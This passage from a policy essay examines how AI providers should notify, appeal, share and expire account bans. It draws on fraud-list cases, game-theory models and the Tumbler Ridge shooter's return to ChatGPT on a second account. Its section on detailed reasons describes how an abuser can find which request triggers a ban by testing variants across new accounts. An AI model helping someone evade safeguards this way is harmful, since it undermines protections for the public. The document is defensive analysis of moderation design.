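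Having a person read every appeal is affordable even at Anthropic's volume. Anthropic received about 15,400 appeals a week in the first half of 2026. If each took ten minutes and a reviewer spent 30 hours a week on them, 86 people could read them all. Harder cases would take longer, but automating approvals and removing obvious spam would reduce the total.

Reviewers need a deadline, and the provider must decide in advance what happens if they miss it. For a minor violation, such as suspected spam, the user should regain ordinary access after, say, seven days without an answer. For a suspected cyberattack, the case should go to a senior reviewer while the restriction stays in place. The consequence of missing a deadline matters more than the date, as the default decisions at Appeals Centre Europe show. A missed deadline there produces a formal win that often restores nothing. Providers should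 also refund wrongly banned customers for the time they lost, which would create a smaller version of the incentive that back pay creates in Washington.

Users need access to their own data throughout the appeal. The Washington drivers had to prove their past earnings, but some couldn't open the app that contained the records. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built a tool that retrieves these records with the driver's permission. It could cut the time to collect them from 25 minutes to two and a half, and the time to prepare a report from two or three hours to two minutes. A banned AI user has the same problem if the conversation that would explain what happened is inside the closed account. OpenAI directed rvarella to a privacy portal for a copy of the data only after the second refusal. The provider should attach the relevant conversation to the notice, or at least offer a download before the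 appeal deadline.

After a successful appeal, the provider must remove the flag as well as the ban. Appeals Centre Europe describes a case in Romania where TikTok had suspended a user for hate speech. The reviewers found no violation and recommended that TikTok restore the post and delete the strike, which it did. If a provider reopens the account but keeps the old flags, a single false positive can close it again.

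When an appeal succeeds, the provider also has to correct the mistake everywhere it was recorded or used. It should recalculate the abuse score, lift restrictions on linked accounts and change the label on the conversation in its training data. If the label stays the same, the next version of the classifier will learn that such conversations are abusive. If several successful appeals involve the same rule, the provider should also review other bans made under that rule.

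### Whether detailed reasons help abusers

Providers often keep their reasons for restricting an account vague because specific reasons could help an abuser avoid detection. This concern is serious because someone who tries 64 versions of a forbidden request and learns which one caused the ban can avoid that version next time.

But a vague notice protects this information only if new accounts are hard to get. Suppose exactly one of the 64 versions triggers a ban, and the ban follows promptly. The abuser can try half of them on a new account and see whether it gets banned. That narrows the list to 32, and five more tests identify the version, so the vague notice adds at most six tests. An honest user with one account can't run any of these tests, so a vague notice can leave them knowing less than the abuser about what triggers a ban.

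Secrecy is more useful when the provider checks identities and each account is expensive, or when bans come too late for users to work out what triggered them. It is also more useful for the most dangerous capabilities, where even a small hint could matter. In most other cases, the provider can tell users what they did without revealing how it found out. The notice should include the conversation and the rule, but omit the classifier's threshold, the signals that link accounts, and the names of people who reported the user.

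When a provider can't show the user the evidence, it should show it to an independent reviewer. EU law takes a similar approach to automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An AI provider could appoint an outside reviewer who can read the whole file and reverse a ban. It should also record every case in which it withheld the details and include extra cases like these in its random audits, because users are least able to correct these bans themselves.

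## Handling identity checks, shared fraud lists and new accounts

How long a ban lasts in practice depends on what the provider attaches it to. A banned user who can open a new account in two minutes hardly needs an appeal, but an appeal may be the only way back for someone who can't.

| What the provider bans | How hard it is to replace | Who else the ban may catch |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Easy, if signing up takes only an email address | Almost nobody |
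| Device | As hard as paying for a new one | Family members, or the next owner |
| Payment card | Moderately hard | Relatives who share the card, or someone whose card a thief used |
| Verified person | Nearly impossible | Victims of identity theft, or people with similar details |
| Organisation | Slow and costly for an established company | Staff and customers who did nothing wrong |

An account ban mostly restricts people who obey it. A wrongly banned user who follows a rule against opening another account stays locked out for the full length of the ban, while a determined abuser may return the same day. Tying the ban to something harder to replace than an account reduces this unfairness but makes each mistaken ban more harmful.

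### Why newcomers pay for cheap accounts

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models an online community whose members can shed a bad reputation by changing their names. In each period, members are paired at random, and each either cooperates or cheats. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other gets −1. Newcomers then replace a share α of the members. Everyone can see the history of every name, but a cheat who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

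When members can't change their names, a mild rule keeps them honest. Each member cheats anyone who broke the rule in the previous period and cooperates with everyone else. A member who breaks the rule by cheating gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next period, getting −1 instead of 1. Anyone with at least an even chance of still being there in the next period therefore has nothing to gain by cheating.

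When names are free, a cheat can escape this punishment. The community can still discourage cheating by making newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate, and established members cheat them with probability q. An established member meets a newcomer with probability α and gains an extra q on average. A newcomer meets an established member with probability 1 − α and loses 2q. The advantage of keeping an old name for one period is therefore:

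αq + 2q(1 − α) = q(2 − α)

A cheat stays for another period with probability 1 − α, so cheating stops paying when (1 − α) · q(2 − α) is at least 1. The smallest value of q that works, and the average payoff V that results in a large community, are:

q = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))
V = 1 − α / (2 − α)

With α = 0.1, members stay for ten periods on average, and established members cheat newcomers 58% of the time. The average payoff falls only from 1 to about 0.95, but a newcomer's payoff in the first period falls from 1 to slightly below zero.

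Friedman and Resnick's main result is that, when α is below 0.3, no equilibrium does significantly better in a large community where a few members cheat by accident or out of malice. A gentler rule would trust newcomers unless someone had cheated in the previous period, but in a large community someone nearly always has, so newcomers would rarely be trusted.

For an AI provider, the dues might be lower usage limits, or no access to the riskiest capabilities, during an account's first weeks. These restrictions can probably be lighter than the dues in the model, because the provider can check each request as well as the account's history. The provider should tell new users when the restrictions end.

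A sign-up fee can replace the dues, but it works poorly when some people are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick consider rich members who mind losing money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. With α = 0.1, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop the rich from cheating and registering again (0.01 × 0.9 × 111 ≈ 1). A lifetime of membership is worth only 10 to a poor member, so poor members would not join. Similarly, the price of a paid plan deters a student more than a well-funded criminal group.

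Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary checks who someone is and certifies a single pseudonym for each community. It uses a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it certify the pseudonym without seeing it. The community can recognise a returning member without learning the person's name. An AI provider could use this design to enforce one account per person without collecting passports itself.

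However, nobody can replace such an identifier, so a mistaken permanent ban would last as long as one under a real name. In the version of the model with fixed names, a single period of punishment is enough because nobody can avoid it. For people who respond to incentives, a month-long ban that they can't escape may deter more than a lifetime ban that they can get around with a new email address. A provider that introduces identity checks should therefore shorten many of its bans. This argument doesn't cover people who are set on causing serious harm, whom the next section discusses.

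### Mistakes on three fraud lists

Banks and payment companies have long tied bans to people and businesses and shared those bans with one another. MATCH is Mastercard's list of merchants whose card-processing agreements have ended for reasons such as fraud. ChexSystems sells US banks reports on people's past bank accounts. Cifas runs a UK fraud database where member companies file and search for cases.

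| | MATCH | ChexSystems | Cifas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry standard** | "Reason to believe" that a listed condition applies | Each bank's judgement, with no common definition of fraud as of 2016 | Reasonable grounds to believe in fraud, with clear, relevant and rigorous evidence |
| **Kept for** | Five years | Five years | Up to six years |
| **Notice** | No stated duty to notify at listing; source and reason on request | The bank that refuses an account must name the screening company | A general notice in advance, but none at filing |
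| **Dispute route** | The listing bank, which must reply within 30 days | ChexSystems or the bank, generally within 30 days | The company, then Cifas, then an ombudsman |

Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), a merchant can be listed on MATCH for reasons ranging from illegal transactions to insolvency and poor data security. A bank that fails to list a merchant risks a penalty, as well as an unfavourable ruling if the merchant's next bank brings a case against it. Mastercard can also penalise banks for leaving errors uncorrected, but the rules provide no compensation for the merchant.

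Banks may accept a merchant on Mastercard's MATCH list, but most processors reject listed merchants automatically, according to *Terminated merchant files* by Stripe, a payment processor. Stripe adds that a merchant listed for too many chargebacks (payments that customers' banks reverse) stays on MATCH even after winning those disputes. Mastercard removes a merchant only if the bank that listed it reports its own error or the merchant fixes a data-security failure. A wrongly listed merchant therefore usually depends on the bank that made the mistake, and may have no practical way off the list until the listing expires.

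One example is Table Steaks, a Colorado restaurant that accepted 12 charges in early 1994 on two cards that may have been stolen. According to the South Dakota Supreme Court's *Table Steaks v. First Premier Bank, N.A.* (2002), Mastercard's computer had approved the sales. The restaurant's card terminal began declining payments on 3 June, during a pool tournament. Its bank took four days to tell the restaurant that it had ended their agreement and put the restaurant on the list that preceded MATCH.

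The restaurant then lost its separate agreement to accept Discover cards because of the listing, and it found no other bank until November 1997. The bank that had listed it asked Mastercard to remove the entry, but Mastercard kept it until July 2000 and didn't tell the restaurant when the entry was gone. A jury awarded $259,000, and the court upheld the verdict. Today's five-year limit would have ended the listing about a year earlier. But under the current rules, Mastercard "may" remove an entry when the bank admits an error and still isn't required to.

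Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens. A writer with 23 years in the business reports in The Green Sheet (2017), a payments trade magazine, that banks had listed "a significant number" of merchants in error, but this is an impression rather than a measured rate.

ChexSystems has a weaker standard for adding entries. Wu and Plat (2016), in *Account Screening Consumer Reporting Agencies*, found that each bank, and sometimes each branch, decided for itself what counted as fraud. They cite an estimate that fraud caused only 2.5% of account closures and overdrafts caused the rest. They also cite a 2011 survey in which about a quarter of banks automatically refused anyone with a negative report. ChexSystems (2025) states that a bank doesn't have to remove an accurate entry after the customer pays the debt, but must mark the debt as paid.

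Wu and Plat describe a case that shows the problem with recording suspicions. A client of a Chicago lawyer deposited a cheque from his mother-in-law, and his bank suspected fraud. There turned out to be no fraud, but a screening company kept reporting "suspected" fraud, and other banks refused him. The entry was arguably accurate, because the bank had suspected him.

Attaching records to real identities can also harm people who never had an account. Wu and Plat report that a summer jobs programme in Los Angeles helped 180 young people apply for bank accounts, and banks refused 40 of them because of negative histories. Many said they had never tried to open an account. Staff suspected that older adults had stolen the young people's identities.

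People have a good chance of finding out about a ChexSystems entry. *Denied bank account*, guidance from the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), explains that a bank that refuses someone because of a screening report must name the company that supplied it, and that the applicant can then get a free copy. The ChexSystems report also names the bank behind each entry. But people who find a mistake may not get it corrected. Wu and Plat conclude from consumer complaints that banks and screening companies often fail to investigate disputes properly.

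Cifas has the strictest entry standard of the three. Its *National Fraud Database Principles* require members to support each case with evidence, not just suspicion. According to Cifas' *Information for consumers*, a record, known as a marker, can contain a person's name, address, documents and device identifiers.

Freemans, a UK catalogue retailer, wrongly recorded a fraud marker against a customer who had fallen behind on her payments, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-6003511*. The customer, Ms H, phoned in May 2025 to arrange a payment plan, but an adviser incorrectly told her that Freemans had sold the debt. She learned of the marker in June, when her employer began disciplinary proceedings, and she later lost her job. The ombudsman found that Freemans hadn't shown that Ms H intended to commit fraud, and ordered it to remove the marker and pay her £1,500. It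 remained unclear whether she lost her job because of the marker alone, since her debts might also have worried her employer.

Freemans misapplied the strict standard, but the standard still helped Ms H because the ombudsman could test the evidence against it. The Chicago lawyer's client, however, could hardly deny that his bank had once suspected him.

Ms H received no notice because, the ombudsman said, a notice "would defeat the object of the marker". In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5951161*, a mortgage lender likewise didn't have to tell an applicant what it had found before it filed a report. Anyone who discovers a marker can complain to the company, then to Cifas. If both refuse, they have six months to go to the ombudsman, according to *Challenging a CIFAS marker*, a guide by the law firm Gherson.

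### How AI companies link accounts to people

OpenAI requires a government identity document, and sometimes a selfie, before it gives access to certain models and features. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* states that each person can verify only one account or organisation, and that trying more than once may lead to blocked access. This makes verification close to a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, except that it is not anonymous.

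The rule could trap people who have done nothing suspicious. A programmer who used a passport to verify a former employer's organisation may be unable to verify a new one, and OpenAI doesn't explain how to cancel the link. It also doesn't say whether someone whose verified account it has banned can ever verify another. As with the Daybreak checks described earlier, staff can't override a failed result. (A later section covers people who lack the right documents.)

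Anthropic also verifies identities, and its *Safeguards* help pages cover this process, a separate verification programme for cybersecurity work, and opening a new account after deleting an old one. Any provider that checks identities has to decide whether to link the result to a ban. If it does, it should delete the link when the ban expires or an appeal succeeds.

A ban can also spread between accounts without a passport check. When OpenAI bans someone for an offence such as using ChatGPT to plan violence, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. This is sensible after a credible threat, but it works only if OpenAI links the right accounts. Two sisters who share a laptop and a payment card could look like one person. If one sister's offence gets both banned, the other needs to be told that her ban came from a link between the accounts, so that she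 can contest the link in her appeal instead of defending her own conversations.

Wrong matches also become more common as a list grows. Suppose a provider compares each new user with 11.4 million entries, one for every account Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026. If each comparison has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match, about 1.1% of innocent newcomers will match someone on the list. MATCH searches for names that sound alike, so Mastercard requires banks to confirm that a result concerns the right merchant. Deleting expired entries therefore protects innocent newcomers as well as the people who were listed.

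Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can send OpenAI a safety identifier to link activity to individual users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends this but doesn't require it, and suggests hashing a username or email address into a code that is hard to reverse. This offers limited privacy, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for matches.

Two businesses that hash the same address in the same way will also produce the same code. OpenAI's guidance doesn't mention comparing codes across businesses, but a business can prevent this by adding its own secret value to each address before hashing. A block on one of its customers, which OpenAI can't currently lift, then won't carry over to another company's product.

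### What sharing between AI companies would change

In describing how it responds to violence, OpenAI lists the police and, in some cases, parents among the people it may contact, but doesn't mention other AI companies. Anthropic compares some of its cases with outside reports on threats. Neither practice amounts to a shared list of banned users like MATCH. The companies may still exchange warnings privately without saying so in their public rules.

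Providers can share descriptions of new attacks without sharing names, and other companies can use those descriptions to improve their detectors and check their own users. Sharing names needs a stronger justification because the company that receives them is relying on someone else's judgement.

The best reason to share names is that abusers can move from one provider to the next. If each of five providers bans someone at the fourth violation, that person can commit 20 violations before losing access to all five. A shared list that took effect instantly would reduce the total to four. Cifas' *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* argues that its database also lets members spot fraud in real time with little inconvenience to applicants. However, no list can stop someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

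Sharing bans spreads mistakes as quickly as correct decisions. Suppose ten million legitimate people use all five providers, and each provider wrongly bans 0.2% of them a year, independently of the others. Without sharing, practically nobody loses access to all five. If every provider automatically copies the others' bans, each person's annual risk of losing access to all five is 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1%, which amounts to nearly 100,000 people a year.

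Providers could prevent most of this by reviewing each listing before acting on it. If the other four providers each independently reject 80% of mistaken listings, only about 160 people would lose access everywhere. The real number would be higher, because reviewers who read the same file tend to make the same mistakes.

When one company copies another's suspicion, the copy can also look like new evidence. Table Steaks lost its Discover agreement because of the first bank's listing. If Discover had then filed its own listing, a third company might have counted the two as separate suspicions, even though the second was based on the first.

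### Rules for a shared list

A provider should list someone only after a reviewer has confirmed a serious and deliberate violation, using evidence that an outsider could check. The Cifas standard is a good starting point. Classifier scores, spam and unresolved suspicions should stay with the provider that recorded them. Wu and Plat suggest a shared "data dictionary" for bank records, and AI companies would need one too, so that they all mean the same thing by "cyber abuse". The list should label victims of identity theft separately from offenders. MATCH has a separate code for stolen identities, and Mastercard warns banks that the real person may not know about the theft.

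A provider that receives a shared fraud listing should review the person's account rather than treat the listing as a ban. It should add its own entry only if it finds new evidence in its own records.

Entries should expire a fixed time after the violation. AI companies have no more reason to adopt the five or six years used by these fraud lists than the seven years used for US credit records. Copying an entry shouldn't extend its expiry date, and every recipient should delete its copy when the original expires.

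Each entry in a shared fraud list should name the provider that filed it, the rule broken and the date of the violation. Any company that refuses or restricts someone because of the list should give that person these details immediately. Notifying a user who already knows about the original ban does little to help fraudsters. If a notice could endanger someone or spoil a police investigation, the provider can delay it until a set date and record the reason.

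The provider that filed an entry should be able to withdraw it at once without the operator's consent, which Table Steaks' bank needed. An independent reviewer needs the same power, because a provider may defend its mistake, as Freemans did. If the provider doesn't answer a dispute within 30 days, the entry should lapse. Under a similar rule for US background checks, the screening company must delete information it can't verify (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, *What happens after I file a dispute*, 2019). The person can also have the revised report sent to anyone who received an employment report about them in the previous two years.

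When a shared entry about an AI account is corrected, everyone who received it should get the correction without the user having to ask. When a bank adds a merchant to MATCH, the system can alert other banks that searched for that merchant in the past 365 days, but the published rules describe no such alert when an entry is removed. The operator of an AI list should log everyone who receives an entry and send them any correction within a day. Each recipient should then confirm that it has lifted the restriction, deleted any flags that came from the entry and recalculated the abuse score. The operator can test this by listing a test account, withdrawing the entry and checking a week later whether any provider still restricts the account.

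## Deciding which violations should bar someone permanently

Accurate records and prompt corrections protect people who did nothing wrong, but a provider also has to decide what to do about people it has good reason to fear. The main safety argument for permanent exclusion is that a few of these people could do so much harm with restored access that one mistake would outweigh thousands of successful second chances.

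### Weighing the harm against the lost access

Let p be the chance that a user will commit serious misuse if access continues, H the harm this would do, and B the value of access to a legitimate user. Restricting the user is worthwhile when:

pH > (1 − p)B

The left side is the harm the provider can expect to prevent, and the right side is the expected loss to a legitimate user. The condition is the same as p > B / (B + H), the limit used earlier for trial restorations. With B = 100, it gives these results:

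| Harm, H | Restrict if p is above | Legitimate users blocked per abuser, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

A provider has to be fairly sure a user is guilty before restricting them over a small harm, but a restriction meant to prevent an extreme harm can be justified even if nearly everyone it affects is innocent.

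In this rule, p is the chance of future misuse, which is easy to confuse with the chance that the user broke a rule in the past. A reviewer may be certain that someone sent spam three years ago and still think they are unlikely to do it again.

For extreme harms, p is also too small for most providers to measure (see the section on expiry periods). Providers should check whether their decision would change if p or H were ten times higher or lower. If it would, that is a reason to choose a restriction that is easy to reverse.

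The rule also assumes that the restriction prevents the harm. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, it expected many providers to soon offer models with strong cyber skills, including some that anyone can download. If an attacker can switch to one of those models, a block may prevent only a tenth of the harm. The limit for H = 1,000,000 then rises from 0.01% to 0.1%.

Published cases of misuse help more with estimating H, the possible harm per abuser, than p, the share of flagged users who are attackers. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, from August 2026, describes a group in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. One organised group can harm many people with an ordinary chatbot. In cybersecurity, the possible harm per abuser has grown as models have become more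 capable. OpenAI said in February that they had gone from completing a few lines of code to working alone for hours or days. Neither source gives p, so a provider has to estimate it from its own accounts.

Taken literally, the rule can also justify restricting people with no flags. If H were ten billion, the limit would be one in 100 million, so if one user in ten million would attempt such an attack, the rule would require the provider to block everybody. This is a good argument for closing the most dangerous functions by default and opening them only to people who pass a check. OpenAI's programme does this for risky cyber work, because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a defender or an attacker. This default doesn't put anyone in a low-trust state, since flagged users and new users face the same restriction.

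### Blocking a capability instead of a person

A full ban also takes away writing help, translation and everything else the product does. Suppose the dangerous function accounts for only 5 of the 100 units of value that a typical legitimate user gets from the product. Blocking that function costs an innocent user 5, and a full ban costs them another 95. The full ban is therefore better only if the extra harm it prevents is greater than:

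95 · (1 − p) / p

With H = 1,000,000 and p = 0.01%, the full ban would have to prevent about 950,000 more units of harm than the narrow block, or 95% of the total. That is impossible if the narrow block already prevents most of the harm. With p = 1%, the full ban would have to prevent only about 9,400 more, or just under 1% of the total. A narrow block is therefore the right response to a weak suspicion. Stronger evidence can justify a full ban if the functions that a narrow block leaves available would help the person cause harm.

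OpenAI can currently block a business's end user permanently for suspicious biology or chemistry activity. The block covers all of OpenAI's models accessed through that business. OpenAI's high confidence in these cases may justify such a broad block, but it doesn't justify having no way to undo a mistake. If OpenAI is right 99% of the time, ten of every 1,000 people it blocks did nothing wrong.

Narrow blocks don't suit every kind of misuse. The scammers in Poipet needed fluent messages, which almost any part of a chatbot can produce, so OpenAI had no special function to withhold. It banned their accounts and blocked new registrations. Planning an attack on a person can also involve mostly ordinary conversation.

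A narrow block can still be a large loss for specialists. The security tester from earlier sections might get 80 of the 100 units from the function that the provider blocks, and so needs a way to regain access to it.

### What clean time proves

Time without a violation is the simplest evidence that p has fallen. Suppose abusers commit a detected violation 0.5 times a month on average, and legitimate users get 0.1 false flags a month. If the provider starts with a suspicion p₀, the probability that a user with t clean months is an abuser is:

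p(t) = p₀ · e^(−0.5t) / (p₀ · e^(−0.5t) + (1 − p₀) · e^(−0.1t))

If someone has a 50% chance of being an abuser, six months without a detected violation lowers that chance to about 8%. This is because only 5% of abusers would go that long without one, compared with 55% of legitimate users. Those months count as evidence only if the person can still use the product.

On these figures, even the most dangerous functions could reopen after about 23 clean months, when a 50% suspicion would fall below 0.01%, the limit for a harm of one million. This assumes that every abuser keeps misbehaving at the same rate, but an attacker who knows the rule could regain access by doing ordinary work for two years.

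The next table shows what happens if one abuser in 100 is that patient. These abusers commit no violations while they wait, and get false flags as often as anyone else.

| Clean months | Suspicion if no abuser waits | Suspicion if 1% of abusers wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 24 | 0.007% | 1.0% |

The suspicion in the last column never falls below about 1%, however long the provider waits. That is low enough to restore ordinary functions, where the possible harm is modest, but it is still 100 times the limit for a harm of one million. The provider therefore should not restore the most dangerous functions based on time alone. A clean record is even weaker evidence when the misuse is hard to detect, as the expiry estimates showed.

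To close the remaining gap, the provider needs evidence that an attacker would struggle to produce. Going from 1% to 0.01% takes evidence that legitimate users are about 100 times as likely as attackers to have. A scanned letter wouldn't be enough, because anyone can forge one. The bank that employs the tester could confirm the work through a contact the provider finds independently, and name the systems the tester may attack. The provider should then restore access for that work and keep monitoring the account, since an approved person can still misuse the function or have the account stolen. Trusted Access likewise leaves OpenAI's usage policies in force and aims to prevent unauthorised testing.

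### An experiment on forgiving misread actions

Game theorists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which people decide how to treat a partner whose bad behaviour may have been accidental. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber report an experiment with 384 people at a Harvard laboratory in 2009 and 2010. In each round, two players chose whether to cooperate, by accepting a loss to give the other player a larger benefit, or to defect, by giving nothing. After each round, the pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another.

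In the main versions, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8. Players knew these odds but saw only what their partner had done, not what the partner had intended. Similarly, an AI provider may see a suspicious request without knowing why the user sent it.

When the benefit of cooperation was 1.5 times its cost, people cooperated in 32% of rounds. When it was two to four times the cost, they cooperated in 49% to 61%. In these more rewarding games, which included random errors, they also kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 42% in a game without errors.

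The researchers then estimated which strategies people were using and simulated how much each would earn against that mix of players. The table shows the results for five of these strategies at the lowest and highest benefit-to-cost ratios.

| Strategy | Payoff at 1.5 times the cost | Payoff at 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defect once after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 29.67 |
| Defect forever after three rounds in a row with a defection | 1.79 | 29.23 |
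| Defect once after each defection | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Defect forever after the first defection | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |

At the highest ratio, players who never forgave a single defection earned 19% less than those who reacted only to two in a row. Those who waited for three bad rounds and then never forgave earned only 1.5% less. How long players waited before punishing therefore mattered much more than whether they later forgave. One likely reason is that games lasted only about eight rounds, so even a permanent punishment was short. Someone who might otherwise use an AI account for years would lose far more to a permanent penalty.

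The result appears to be reliable. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one repeat of the experiment, which succeeded in 2016.

For AI accounts, the game's results support leniency towards minor, ambiguous flags on accounts that are valuable to their owners, but not towards extreme risks. In the game, a defection made the other player lose a few points, which later cooperation could make up for, but the harm from one serious attack can outweigh all the benefits of a second chance.

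Players could also have exploited leniency. At the highest ratio, a player who defected in the first round and then followed the most successful strategy would have earned slightly more, 29.73. Fudenberg and colleagues found little sign that anyone did this, and suggest that such strategies may not fit people's intuitions about cooperation. A provider can't count on attackers to overlook the same opportunity, especially if it publishes its rules. When cooperation was worth little, always defecting earned the most, so forgiveness won't persuade the one-off attackers described earlier to cooperate.

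### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. OpenAI didn't contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

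OpenAI's ban didn't keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which the company discovered only after the police named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it didn't detect her second account.

Victims' families and survivors are suing OpenAI. They allege that the company's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. British Columbia has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

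The families also dispute that the shooter evaded any safeguard. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter* quotes a support message that, according to the lawsuits, OpenAI gives to people with deactivated accounts. According to the message, they can register again after 30 days, or immediately with another email address. The message refers to a "deletion", so OpenAI may have written it for people who close their own accounts. If banned users received it too, OpenAI's support service was undermining the company's bans.

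These claims are still in dispute. In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). A California judge has since ordered the release of the shooter's conversations (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 5 December 2026). The conversations may clarify what the reviewers knew.

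OpenAI has made several changes since it banned the first account:

- **Police referrals:** the criteria now allow for a user who never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under these criteria.
- **Returning users:** OpenAI promised to improve its detection of people who come back after a ban, and to give priority to the most dangerous ones.
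- **Parents:** OpenAI now notifies parents with linked accounts if their child breaks its rules on violence, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.
- **Earlier intervention:** in late October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give more cautious answers when recent chats show warning signs of violence, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes. ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several of them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

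The case shows that banning an account doesn't necessarily exclude its owner. The ban may have made her harder to watch, because her flags stayed with the closed account while the second one looked like a newcomer's. OpenAI could have kept the first account open under close supervision, but she might have opened another one anyway, and OpenAI would have struggled to defend serving someone its reviewers considered dangerous. A better answer is to carry the record over to any new account, with the safeguards against false matches described in the previous section.

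Whether to ban someone is also a separate question from whether to call the police. A ban protects the product from misuse, but the person may still have a weapon at home. When a provider believes that someone may be about to kill, the most important decision is whether to tell somebody who can intervene.

The case doesn't show that an effective ban would have prevented the shooting. She could have used another chatbot or none, and nobody has shown publicly that the second account helped her. The case also doesn't show how dangerous banned users are in general, because that depends on how many people OpenAI bans for similar conversations. If one in 100 becomes a killer, p is 1%, but if it's one in 100,000, p is 0.001%.

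OpenAI hasn't yet published enough data to show which violations should bar someone permanently. The company made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. It plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027. The most useful additions would be the number of bans for violence, how many of those users returned on new accounts, and how many referrals the police considered credible.

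### Matching the restriction to the severity

For almost every violation, a "permanent" restriction should have no automatic end date, but the provider should still be able to lift it. The provider should always consider evidence that a thief used the account, that it confused the user with someone else or that the detector was wrong, even after it has rejected an appeal. It should also review restrictions without an end date every two years, because the user's work, the detector and the available safeguards may have changed.

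The provider should restrict a person more heavily as the evidence gets stronger. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* reports that ChatGPT may first warn people who seek child sexual abuse material, and that repeated violations may lead to permanent removal. A warning is reasonable when the only evidence is an unconfirmed classifier flag, as long as the provider still blocks the request. Once a reviewer has confirmed a deliberate attempt, a warning is too lenient.

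The table applies these principles. Its expiry periods follow the invented examples in the section on how long a flag should count, so a provider should replace them with periods based on its own measurements. Only the last two rows describe full bans without an end date.

| Violation | What to block | Expiry | Evidence needed for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor:** spam or a forbidden tool | The misused function | About three months, or as soon as the user fixes the cause | None |
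| **Serious:** confirmed fraud against several people | The whole account | One to two years | An identity check, then limited access at first |
| **Severe but unconfirmed:** suspected preparation of a cyberattack | Advanced cybersecurity functions | None for those functions | Verified identity, and permission confirmed by the owner of the systems |
| **Severe and confirmed:** a damaging cyberattack | The whole account and the person's other accounts | About three years for ordinary functions, none for advanced cybersecurity | Time for ordinary functions; for the rest, the evidence in the row above and a senior reviewer's approval |
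| **Extreme but unconfirmed:** suspected work on biological or chemical weapons | Dangerous biology and chemistry functions | None | Confirmation from an institution that supervises the work, and a specialist's review |
| **Threat to life:** a credible plan to kill or seriously injure someone | All access, with a police referral if the danger is imminent | None | A specialist's review, with evidence from outside the account that the danger has passed |
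| **Extreme and confirmed:** a deliberate attempt to build a mass-casualty weapon or produce child sexual abuse material | All access | None | Proof that the decision was a mistake |

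## Checking who bears the mistakes

A provider can choose sensible penalties for every type of violation and still treat some legitimate users much worse than others. A fairness check has to compare what share of each group is wrongly restricted, how long those users stay restricted, and how much the restriction harms them.

### Equal error rates can hide unequal treatment

Suppose, using invented figures, that two groups each contain one million legitimate users and the system wrongly restricts 0.2% of each group a year. People in group B regain access half as fast as people in group A. The earlier formula p = a / (a + b) gives the share of each group restricted at any one time.

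| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly restricted each year | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Average time until access returns | 2 months | 4 months |
| Wrongly restricted at any one time | 333 | 666 |
| Loss per person for each month without access | $10 | $30 |
| Total loss each year | $40,000 | $240,000 |

Group B has twice as many people locked out and loses six times as much money, but a team that compared only false-positive rates would see no difference. People in group B might struggle to write an appeal in a second language or lack the document that an identity check requires. Their work might also set off new flags while they wait. In an earlier example, specialists took almost eight months to complete three clean months, while the heavy user took 3.5 months.

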